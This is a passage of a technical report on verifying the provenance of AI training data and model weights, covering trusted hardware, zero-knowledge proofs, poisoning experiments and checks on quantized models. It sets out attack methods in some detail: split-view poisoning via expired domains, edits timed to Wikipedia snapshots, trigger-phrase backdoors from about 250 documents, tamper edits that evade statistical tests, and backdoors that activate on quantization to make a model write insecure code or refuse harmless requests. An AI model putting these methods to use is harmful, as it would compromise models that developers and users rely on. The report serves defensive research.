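The laboratory must trust the verifier with its data, weights and code, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The checks are heuristics, and there is no proof that they withstand every attack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol does not apply when the trainer cannot know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, which is now routine in training language models. It also lists proving that a model did *not* use a given dataset as a problem for future research.

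### Attestation by trusted hardware

A laboratory can instead produce evidence during training by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key that the verifier can trace to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a process on recent hardware in which the verifier checks one report on the protected virtual machine and another on the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after this attestation passes.

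By themselves, these reports identify the software at launch but not the dataset. In *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the trusted program trains a model from a dataset, an architecture file and a configuration file, and the hardware signs a statement tying the finished model to all three. The verifier checks the hardware's signature and confirms that the program's hash belongs to code whose behaviour she knows.

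Anyone checking a chip's attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer, because the scheme depends on the manufacturer's key. The hardware also cannot establish where a file came from before it reached the machine, so Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers for data provenance. For example, the chip can attest that the program read a file with a certain digest, but a hospital would have to certify that the file contains its records.

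Spoczynski and colleagues extend attestation to the whole pipeline, so that each step in preparing data and training a model leaves a signed record. They tried a prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. Their threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers of trusted hardware have increasingly given up physical protection for speed. The lack of physical protection is a serious weakness if the laboratory under suspicion owns the machines. Renting them from an independent cloud company would help, as long as the company and the laboratory do not collude.

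Trusted hardware can also slow training. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that each training step on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long as normal on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs constantly exchange updates to the weights and must encrypt and authenticate every message. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times. The slowdown is much smaller when running a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports an overhead of less than 7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the overhead for deployed models is a poor guide to the overhead for training.

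*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) offers a compromise for older GPUs without this protection. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and a trusted processor repeats a random sample of them. This takes less computation than repeating them all but, like retraining random segments, may miss a single altered step.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that somebody performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. To apply this to training, a laboratory publishes commitments that fix the dataset and weights without disclosing them, then proves that it computed the updates correctly. The verifier does not have to trust a chip manufacturer, but she does have to trust the proof software and the cryptographic assumptions. She must also know the training procedure, which, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of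 End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, may be a trade secret.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. One early system handled logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. *zkDL* (2023) moved to neural networks by compressing the proof across layers and training steps. Kaizen, another system for neural networks, chains its proofs so that each one also confirms that the previous one was valid, which keeps the proof from growing with the length of training (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023). *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handled larger models by proving only the training of a small adapter while the original weights stayed fixed.

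The table lists these systems' reported overhead. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives the figures for logistic regression and the size of Kaizen's model, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's time.

| System | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early logistic-regression proof | Classifier with 1,024 input features | 72 seconds and a 350-megabyte proof for one pass over 262,144 records |
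| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second for a batch of 64 examples |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per training step |
| zkLoRA | Adapter for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model | 249 seconds for the proof and 554 seconds for commitments, for one example |

The systems prove different things on different hardware, so their speeds in the table are not directly comparable. But at the rate in the last row, proving a thousand fine-tuning examples would take about nine days on the single GPU that Liao and colleagues used, so the method is far from covering an ordinary training run. Checking each proof takes under 4 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite an even more demanding case, a private training proof that took on the order of 100 hours with CIFAR-10, a small image dataset.

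Repeating the training takes far less time if an auditor is allowed to see the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that its method took 6 seconds for training and auditing on a VGG-11 task that it compared with Kaizen's.

Liang and colleagues prove a test result, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The laboratory commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the laboratory proves how well the committed model scores on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. Committing first stops the laboratory from tailoring the model to the test or swapping in a better one. But the proof does not show which data the laboratory trained on, and the test, like others, can miss a backdoor.

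### From a recorded origin to safe content

Stokes and colleagues write that authenticating a system's components "ensures the trustworthiness of the final prediction results", but this follows only if the components were trustworthy when their creators signed them. Even a proof that the laboratory trained on the signed data cannot show that they were.

A provenance record can reveal later changes to data that was originally good. If the publisher of a list of links also records each page's hash, a laboratory downloading the pages can detect and reject any page that an attacker has swapped after buying its domain. The check will also reject pages that changed for innocent reasons, but the laboratory could avoid losing these pages by downloading stored copies of the originals.

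Provenance also helps when someone discovers that a source was bad. Suppose the laboratory learns in June that an attacker controlled a forum for a week in March. If its records include sources and download dates, it can find the affected pages, the datasets that contain them and the models trained on those datasets. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, describes combining model signatures, build records and bills of materials to run this kind of search, ideally before the affected models go into use, but presents it as a goal that existing tools could support. The laboratory's search would reach the insurer only if the volunteer had recorded which release he converted. The laboratory would still have to retrain or withdraw its model. Good records shorten this clean-up but may not help anyone notice the attack sooner.

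An accurate provenance record does not show that data is safe if the source was bad from the start. If an attacker publishes a poisoned page before anyone collects it, the laboratory's record of the page will be accurate, and a zero-knowledge proof of training on it will be valid. The proof's privacy could make the poison harder to find, since the verifier may never read the data. To judge the page, the laboratory needs other evidence about the text itself or its source, such as whether strangers can edit the site.

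A signature on sensor data can show which device captured the data, but not why someone captured it. C2PA claims that a signature traceable to the sensing device gives assurance that an input is not part of an attempt to extract a model. But an attacker can take thousands of photographs with a camera that signs them, then use them as queries to extract the model.

An authorised person can also sign a false entry. An employee of a data supplier could write poisoned examples and label them as licensed medical text, and the supplier's signature would still be valid. Spoczynski and colleagues count producers who misstate their dependencies among the possible attackers. An attested pipeline can expose a skipped or reordered step, but it cannot show what happened before the supplier's file entered the pipeline. A signature from the hospital that supposedly provided the text would be better evidence,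 because the employee could not produce it without the hospital's help or its key.

A public ledger at least prevents the supplier from quietly replacing the false entry once people become suspicious. This preserves evidence for investigators and may deter a company that depends on its reputation, but it is unlikely to deter someone who uploads a dataset under a name they plan to use only once.

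## Experiments with poisoned training data

A record of where a page came from might help a laboratory find harmful pages, though it cannot show that a page is harmless. An attacker who controls a few suppliers can poison only the data those suppliers send, so the poisoned data should cluster by source. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues tested whether a defender could use that clustering to filter out poisoned data (*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*).

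### Judging data by its source

The IBM researchers assumed that every data point arrives with a provenance record that nobody can forge. The defender picks one item in the record, such as the device that took a reading or the credit-card account behind a transaction, and sorts the training data into groups that share it. For each group, the defender trains the model once on all the untrusted data and once with that group left out. Let D be the untrusted data, Dᵢ the group, and A(X) the accuracy of a model trained on X, measured on a separate set of data known to be good. The defender discards the group if

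A(D \ Dᵢ) > A(D),

which means that the model does better without it.

An older method called RONI (reject on negative impact) makes a similar comparison for single data points. One bad point among a thousand barely changes a model, but a hundred from the same device may change it a lot. Testing whole groups also takes far fewer training runs.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a set of devices that supply data to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two categories. They used an artificial dataset with two features, and the 4s and 0s from a standard collection of handwritten digits. On the artificial data, with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the poison cut average accuracy by about 20 per cent. The filter needed at least 120 trusted data points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it was nearly as accurate as a model trained without poison.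 On the digits, 150 trusted examples were enough. RONI did worse than the filter in both tests.

The results were less consistent when the researchers varied the share of compromised devices. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the artificial data, with 50 data points from each device.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Filter by source | RONI | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 93.1 |
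| 20% | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 | 93.0 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 92.7 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 91.4 |

In the first row, the filter made the results worse, probably because it excluded honest devices. The filter helped most in the middle of the range, although the jump at 50 per cent suggests that these averages are noisy. With 100 points per device, the benefit disappeared once half the devices were compromised, because both models in each comparison had learned mostly from poisoned data.

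The simulation also favored the defender. Each compromised device sent only poisoned data, but a careful attacker could mix a few bad readings into many good ones, so that removing the device would reduce accuracy overall. Baracaldo and colleagues left colluding sources to future work.

They also proposed a version for defenders who have no trusted data. It splits each group between a training set and a test set, and removes the suspect group from both before comparing the models. In a toy example with 200 good points and 30 bad ones, removing the poison from the training set alone lowered measured accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the poisoned test points matched the poisoned model's predictions. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A defender without provenance data could not do this, since nothing would link the bad points in one set to those in the other.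 The toy example is the only evidence for this version.

The method needs roughly one extra training run per source, which is reasonable for twelve sensors but infeasible for a language model trained on millions of websites. It also relies on the poison lowering the model's accuracy, which backdoors are designed to avoid.

Some attacks without a trigger are nearly as hard to detect from overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at junctions in Melbourne. After he relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the network mistook 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Trucks made up only 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by no more than that share.

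The attack is less subtle than its headline rate of 0.5 per cent suggests, because those 48 labels were about a quarter of the truck recordings available for training. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since they give about 182 truck recordings in the training set but 192 flipped truck labels in the largest attack. Checking accuracy separately for each kind of vehicle would expose this attack, and a defender could use that check in the filter by source, which works with any measure of performance.

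Dahme proposes a signed pipeline in which each stage signs its output, a Merkle tree covers the recordings and labels, and training stops if the tree's root has changed. He wrote code for the Merkle check and shows the error message it prints for an altered list, but he doesn't report measuring how well the defence works. The possible attackers he lists include an annotation company and a malicious insider, either of whom could change the labels before anyone signs them.

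Few experiments directly test provenance as a defence against poisoning. Dahme's pipeline and VAMP, the earlier system from Stokes and colleagues, are mainly designs. Most of the relevant experiments measure attacks and bear on provenance only indirectly, by showing how much bad data an attacker needs and how that data could get past a record of sources.

### Buying part of a dataset

Large image datasets are often lists of links with captions. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can cheaply buy lapsed domains behind those links and serve different images from them. They call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher of the list saw one image and later users receive another.

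"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for which it priced an attack. For LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M, another such list, was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Collecting the links had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had lapsed in that time.

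The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although they served only error messages. To measure the effect of an attack, they altered images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Replacing the same number of images could also make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

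They then looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none in two datasets. The closest match was a speculator who had bought a lapsed domain and was showing adverts on it.

Published hashes stop split-view poisoning completely if the publisher's first copy was clean and the user checks downloads against the hashes. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

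But the check rejects a lot of harmless data. CC3M, a dataset from 2018, originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the links still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the original hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of the images still online. The search for attacks suggests that almost all of these had changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for images that look alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches a perceptual hash.

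Hashes also help only if users check them. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset verified the hashes.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Hashes don't help if the poison is in the publisher's own copy. Developers train on official snapshots of Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders can predict when the snapshot will reach each article. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it is copied. Edits made at random times will rarely affect a training set, because most vandalism on Wikipedia disappears within minutes.

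At the time of the study, a snapshot of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order. Wikimedia, which runs the site, published the starting time. If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after it began, the next one would probably do the same. An attacker could therefore time an edit to within about an hour, and roughly 32 per cent of the corrections in the researchers' data took longer than that. The attacker has to edit before the snapshot reaches the article, but not so early that a volunteer may have time to undo the change. Allowing for both constraints, the researchers estimated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would enter the snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2.

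The researchers did not edit Wikipedia themselves, and they note that its limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below these rates. But poisoning a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia could still be enough to plant a backdoor.

They suggest two changes to how Wikipedia takes and publishes its snapshots. If Wikipedia took snapshots of its articles in random order over 24 hours, they estimate that 89.5 per cent of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each article for a day before publishing the snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during that time. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted bad edits from 50 to 90 per cent. An edit history is a kind of provenance record, and the publisher can use it here to identify text that nobody has had time to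 review.

### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that larger models are safer from poisoning. This assumption followed from how researchers used to describe attacks, by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to control the same share. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

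The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 260 billion for the largest models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They intended the backdoor to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

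To test the attack, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in the perplexity of the generated text. Perplexity is high when each word is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, yet the attack was about equally effective on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that although larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, they also learn more from each example.

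Other experiments gave similar results. The researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

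However, making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result challenges thinking about poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, but argues that it does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

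Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in this way survives the safety training a model goes through before release. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, by an amount that varied with how they had inserted it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as showing that a backdoor like this survives two common methods of post-training, but Souly and colleagues list that question as future work and call the earlier evidence on it inconclusive.

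The finding also applies to backdoors and not to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's general quality declines when a known share of its training text is corrupt. In their runs, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything must therefore control a noticeable share of the data. Vetting most of it is a good defence against that attacker. It is a much weaker one against somebody who needs only a fixed number of documents.

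### How much vetting would be enough

Suppose a laboratory collects a billion documents, and 99.9 per cent of them come from publishers it has vetted. The rest still amounts to

10⁹ × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000,000 documents,

which is 4,000 times the 250 in the experiment. An attacker would have to supply only one in every 4,000 of the unvetted documents. To leave fewer than 250, the laboratory would have to vet more than 99.999975 per cent of the collection.

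This calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a dataset of that size. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, a billion of them would contain about 1.7 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as the largest model in the study was trained on. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's documents get through the laboratory's filters, that the backdoor survives later training and, in the defender's favour, that everything from the vetted publishers is clean.

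Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how many planted documents would get through. Their attacker uses automated accounts to post comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the copies through the filters used for a real training set, Dolma 3. They estimated

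P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first factor is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the language and quality filters. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker can find pages with comments in advance, about 6,300 posts would be enough. Both figures are based on the assumption that the attacker can post in every comment section, so they somewhat understate the effort needed.

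Graf and colleagues found that the text of online adverts did not appear in what a crawler saves, so an attacker could not use it to poison training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. This rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

In a separate test, Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference, and fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but the models were small, and the test involved a stated preference rather than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

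The comment attack also undermines the idea of a vetted source, because a provenance record organised by website will attribute an attacker's comment under a newspaper article to the newspaper. Wikipedia presents a similar problem. It supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, so a billion documents with the same mix would include about 670,000 of its articles. If timed edits could poison 6.5 per cent of them, about 43,600 poisoned documents would come from a source that most laboratories would probably trust, and even a far less successful attacker could poison 250.

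Advocates of provenance have a good reply to the coverage calculation, which is that records show the laboratory where to look. Suppose it can afford to have people read 10,000 documents. If it picks them at random from the whole billion, the chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents is about 0.25 per cent. If all the poison is in the unvetted million and the laboratory picks from there, the chance is

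1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

If the laboratory found one poisoned document, it could use the provenance record to find everything else from the same supplier. It could also limit how many documents it accepts from any unvetted source, or drop the million unvetted documents and lose only a thousandth of its data.

The reply works only if readers can recognise poison and the laboratory has vetted nearly everything. Readers would easily spot a page that ends in random words, but they could easily miss a friendly comment about an aircraft manufacturer. The figure of 99.9 per cent vetted is also optimistic for a model trained on the open web. According to Graf and colleagues, 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Carlini and colleagues observe that such an archive has no trusted original to compare it with, and that decisions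 about which sites to trust are "ad-hoc at best". A laboratory that dropped every unvetted page would have very little left to train on.

Using provenance records to narrow the search for poisoned data is more useful for fine-tuning. A company may fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples from a handful of contractors, so it can find out who wrote each one and easily exclude a supplier. In the attack on the Llama model, adding more clean examples did not reduce the poison's effect, which shows that fine-tuning data needs this protection.

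### Tracing a bad answer to its data

If poisoned data gets into the training set, a laboratory that notices strange behaviour in its model will want to know which examples caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji, Zheng and Zhao, 2022) addresses this problem for neural networks, and later researchers have extended the search to language models.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method called RepT. Given a prompt that produces bad behaviour, RepT uses the model's internal representations to rank the training examples by how likely they are to have caused it. In one test, the researchers poisoned 5 per cent of 5,000 instruction examples by adding a short trigger to the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. RepT identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. Methods that compare the examples' effects on the model's weights did poorly because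 the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

A poisoned coding assistant can suggest insecure code to programmers. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that relies on the fact that malicious suggestions tend to resemble the training examples that caused them. It reduces a suggestion to a fingerprint of the features that stay the same across variations, then searches the fine-tuning data for matches. It does not require knowledge of how the attacker made the poisoned examples.

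These methods are promising for fine-tuning, but tracing poisoned data is much harder when a model was trained on the open web. Five per cent of 5,000 examples is 250, the same number as in the pretraining study, but finding 250 documents among a billion means searching a collection 200,000 times as large. The investigator also needs an example of the bad behaviour to start from, and a backdoor may not produce one until the attacker uses the trigger.

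A tracing method can pick out a suspicious example, and a provenance record can then show who supplied it and which other datasets contain it. Without tracing, the laboratory would not know which of a billion entries to look up. It can combine the two only if it has kept both the training data and the record of its sources. If a contractor supplied a poisoned file, the record would identify the contractor and every other file from the same firm. If the poison were 250 comments posted under other people's articles, the record would identify only the websites, so the laboratory could remove the pages but would not know whom to exclude.

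## Experiments with models altered between signing and use

Even if the laboratory trains on clean data and signs the result, the insurer may run a different model. People routinely fine-tune, quantize and repackage open-weight models, or merge several by combining their weights. All of these altered models fail a check against the laboratory's signature, whether the volunteer converted the model honestly or planted a backdoor.

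Quantized copies are especially common. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face in the GGUF formats it studied, and more than 100 million downloads through popular tools.

Anyone who makes a derived model can sign it and name the original in the manifest. Whether an outsider can check that claim depends on how the model was changed. Quantization is a calculation on existing weights, so an outsider could in principle repeat it and compare the results. The same should be true of most merges. Repeating fine-tuning would require the data used for it and, as with other training, would seldom give an exact match. Quantization is therefore one of the easier cases for checking signed lineage, and Liu and Tsai measured how often outsiders have enough information to check it.

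### Rebuilding popular quantized models

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They checked one file from each repository and found that no publisher had recorded enough for a stranger to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

| What a stranger needs | Repositories that provide it |
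|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and any calibration statistics | 148 of 198 |
| The release of the conversion program | 19 of 198 |
| The compiler, processor type and rounding settings used to build that program | 0 of 198 |
| All of these | 0 of 198 |

Part of this result follows from the file format. GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor, so a publisher would have to record them elsewhere, such as in the model card (the description on the repository's page). Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards and found none that recorded them. The figure of 148 is generous, because for a fine-tuned model it may count the parent's weights. If the repository itself must include full-precision weights, the number falls to 111.

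Someone without a full record can still guess the missing settings and check whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tested this on four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most, by trying to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files.

They then supplied two missing settings, the exact recipe and a compiler setting that controls rounding. The publisher had labelled the files with the name of a standard preset but kept some parts of the models at higher precision than that preset does. With both settings in place, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an x86 processor, the type in most desktop computers, and five matched on an Arm processor.

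Two of the three failures on Arm were harmless because one part of each file encoded zeros in a different but equivalent way. The third file failed on both processors. The publisher had made it with an older release of the conversion program, which compiles differently on different processors. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none produced the right bytes.

The recipe mattered for other files too. The publisher offered one small Qwen model in 23 quantized versions, and Liu and Tsai could rebuild all of them with the recipe but none from the name on the card alone. They got a similar result with an IBM Granite model, but the same publisher had quantized both models, so the trial mostly shows what one unusually open publisher leaves out. It does show that some of the files people download can be rebuilt exactly.

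For one model, they also reproduced the step before quantization, in which the publisher converts the developer's original release to a 16-bit GGUF file. A complete check would need this step because the developer signs the original release, but quantization starts from the 16-bit copy.

### Why honest conversions differ

Computers round the results of most calculations. To compute a × b + c, a program may round the product before adding c, or round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 then gives 0 if the program has already rounded the product, and 0.0001 if it hasn't.

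Quantization can turn such tiny differences into different files. The conversion program divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight w as a whole number q, along with a scale s and an offset m for the block, so that

w ≈ s × q + m.

If m is 0 and the scale s is 0.1, a weight of 0.36 is 3.6 times the scale, so the program stores 4. The program chooses the scale by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest error. If a rounding difference leads it to choose 0.104 instead, the same weight is about 3.46 times the scale, and the program stores 3.

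Liu and Tsai converted one set of weights on two computers with llama.cpp's default settings. Three of the four formats they tried produced different bytes on the two computers. When they told the compiler to round after every operation, all four matched. This setting raised the perplexity of the one quantized model they tested by 0.06 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change. By September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not made it the default.

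Calibration statistics, which the converter uses to decide which weights to store most accurately, are a harder problem. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the statistics for one model from the same sample text. None of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.005 per cent. Quantizing with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its weights). The publisher therefore has to release the exact statistics file, and whoever signs the conversion should include its hash.

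### What the converter would have to sign

The volunteer's signature on his quantized file does not link it to the laboratory's weights. He could claim a link by adding the hash of those weights to his manifest, but this would not prove it, because he could list that hash beside any file.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer sign a list of all the conversion's inputs, including that hash, so that others can test his claim. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed reports in a transparency log on whether their output matched his. The insurer could read these reports without repeating the conversion itself. If the conversion has only one correct output, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose a dishonest volunteer.

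Rounding matters to security because if two honest rebuilders can get different files, a mismatch no longer shows that anyone cheated. The proposal copies a practice from ordinary software. The Debian project spent about a decade making its packages reproducible and now succeeds with over 96 per cent of them on one common platform. Making model converters reproducible is technically easier in some respects, since one compiler setting removes most of the variation that Liu and Tsai found, but somebody would still have to do the rebuilding and run the log of reports.

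Rebuilding a random sample of the file would take less work but would miss small changes. If an attacker alters m of the file's N blocks and a rebuilder checks k of them at random, the chance of catching the change is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 800,000 checks. If only one is altered, it takes checks on 95 per cent of the file.

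### Telling tampering from rounding

Without an exact match, a verifier could still check whether the differences look like rounding. Liu and Tsai tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, measuring each change as a fraction of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. An untampered rebuild with different rounding changed 0.22 per cent of the 4-bit weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. The smallest change a tamperer can make to a stored number, moving it up or down by one step, typically shifted the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much.

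Counting the larger changes was enough to catch tampering spread at random. When the verifier knew which two environments to compare, the test reliably detected changes to between 0.02 and 0.1 per cent of the weights, depending on the environments. A verifier who doesn't know the environment has to tolerate the largest difference that any environment might produce without tampering, so an attacker could randomly change almost 2 million of the 1.1 billion weights undetected.

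An attacker who picks weights with unusually small steps, instead of changing weights at random, could hide about 4.7 million edits, although edits that small have limited influence on the model. Liu and Tsai also aimed small edits at the model's handling of one chosen word. On two of three prompts, these edits changed the model's next word without triggering any of Liu and Tsai's tests. For example, the edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

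Most attackers would want to do far more than change one word in a short prompt, and Liu and Tsai didn't try to build a full backdoor this way. But the result still shows that these statistics can't be relied on as a guarantee. An exact comparison would catch even one altered weight, if the conversion has a unique output.

### Weights that turn harmful when quantized

Converting a model honestly can also make it harmful. With a scale of 0.1 and no offset, quantization stores weights of 0.27 and 0.34 as the same number, 3. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become nearly identical after quantization. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this to publish a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once an innocent third party quantizes it.

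The experiments covered three models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, in nine GGUF formats. The table gives results (%) for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, in a popular 4-bit format. Each row describes a separate attack.

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |
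| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.2 |
| Mentions a chosen brand | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86.9 |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original and had almost the same general knowledge score, so someone comparing the two would probably have preferred it. The attacker didn't need to know which quantization format people would choose. After quantization, a single model prepared for all nine formats wrote code without detected vulnerabilities 11 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the format.

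Recomputing the conversion cannot catch this attack because the volunteer did exactly what he claimed, so every honest rebuilder gets the same harmful file and reports a match. Liu and Tsai therefore exclude such attacks from their guarantee. They also ran the published attack code on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working attack. This suggests that the attack takes some skill or tuning, though they describe the run as preliminary.

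Signing the original weights still limits who can carry out the attack. If a stranger uploads a doctored copy of the laboratory's model, the volunteer can detect it by checking the laboratory's signature before converting anything. The check does not help if the attacker works inside the laboratory, or if the insurer chose a model fine-tuned by a small company that turns out to be hostile, because the insurer meant to accept those signatures.

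The obvious remedy is to test the model in the form people will run. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) lists, among the conditions for the attack to succeed, that security testing happens at full precision and that users quantize the model afterwards. Testing the quantized file removes that advantage for the attacker, but the test still has to check for the harmful behaviour the attacker planted. A company that checks only whether the model answers questions correctly may not notice that it writes insecure code.

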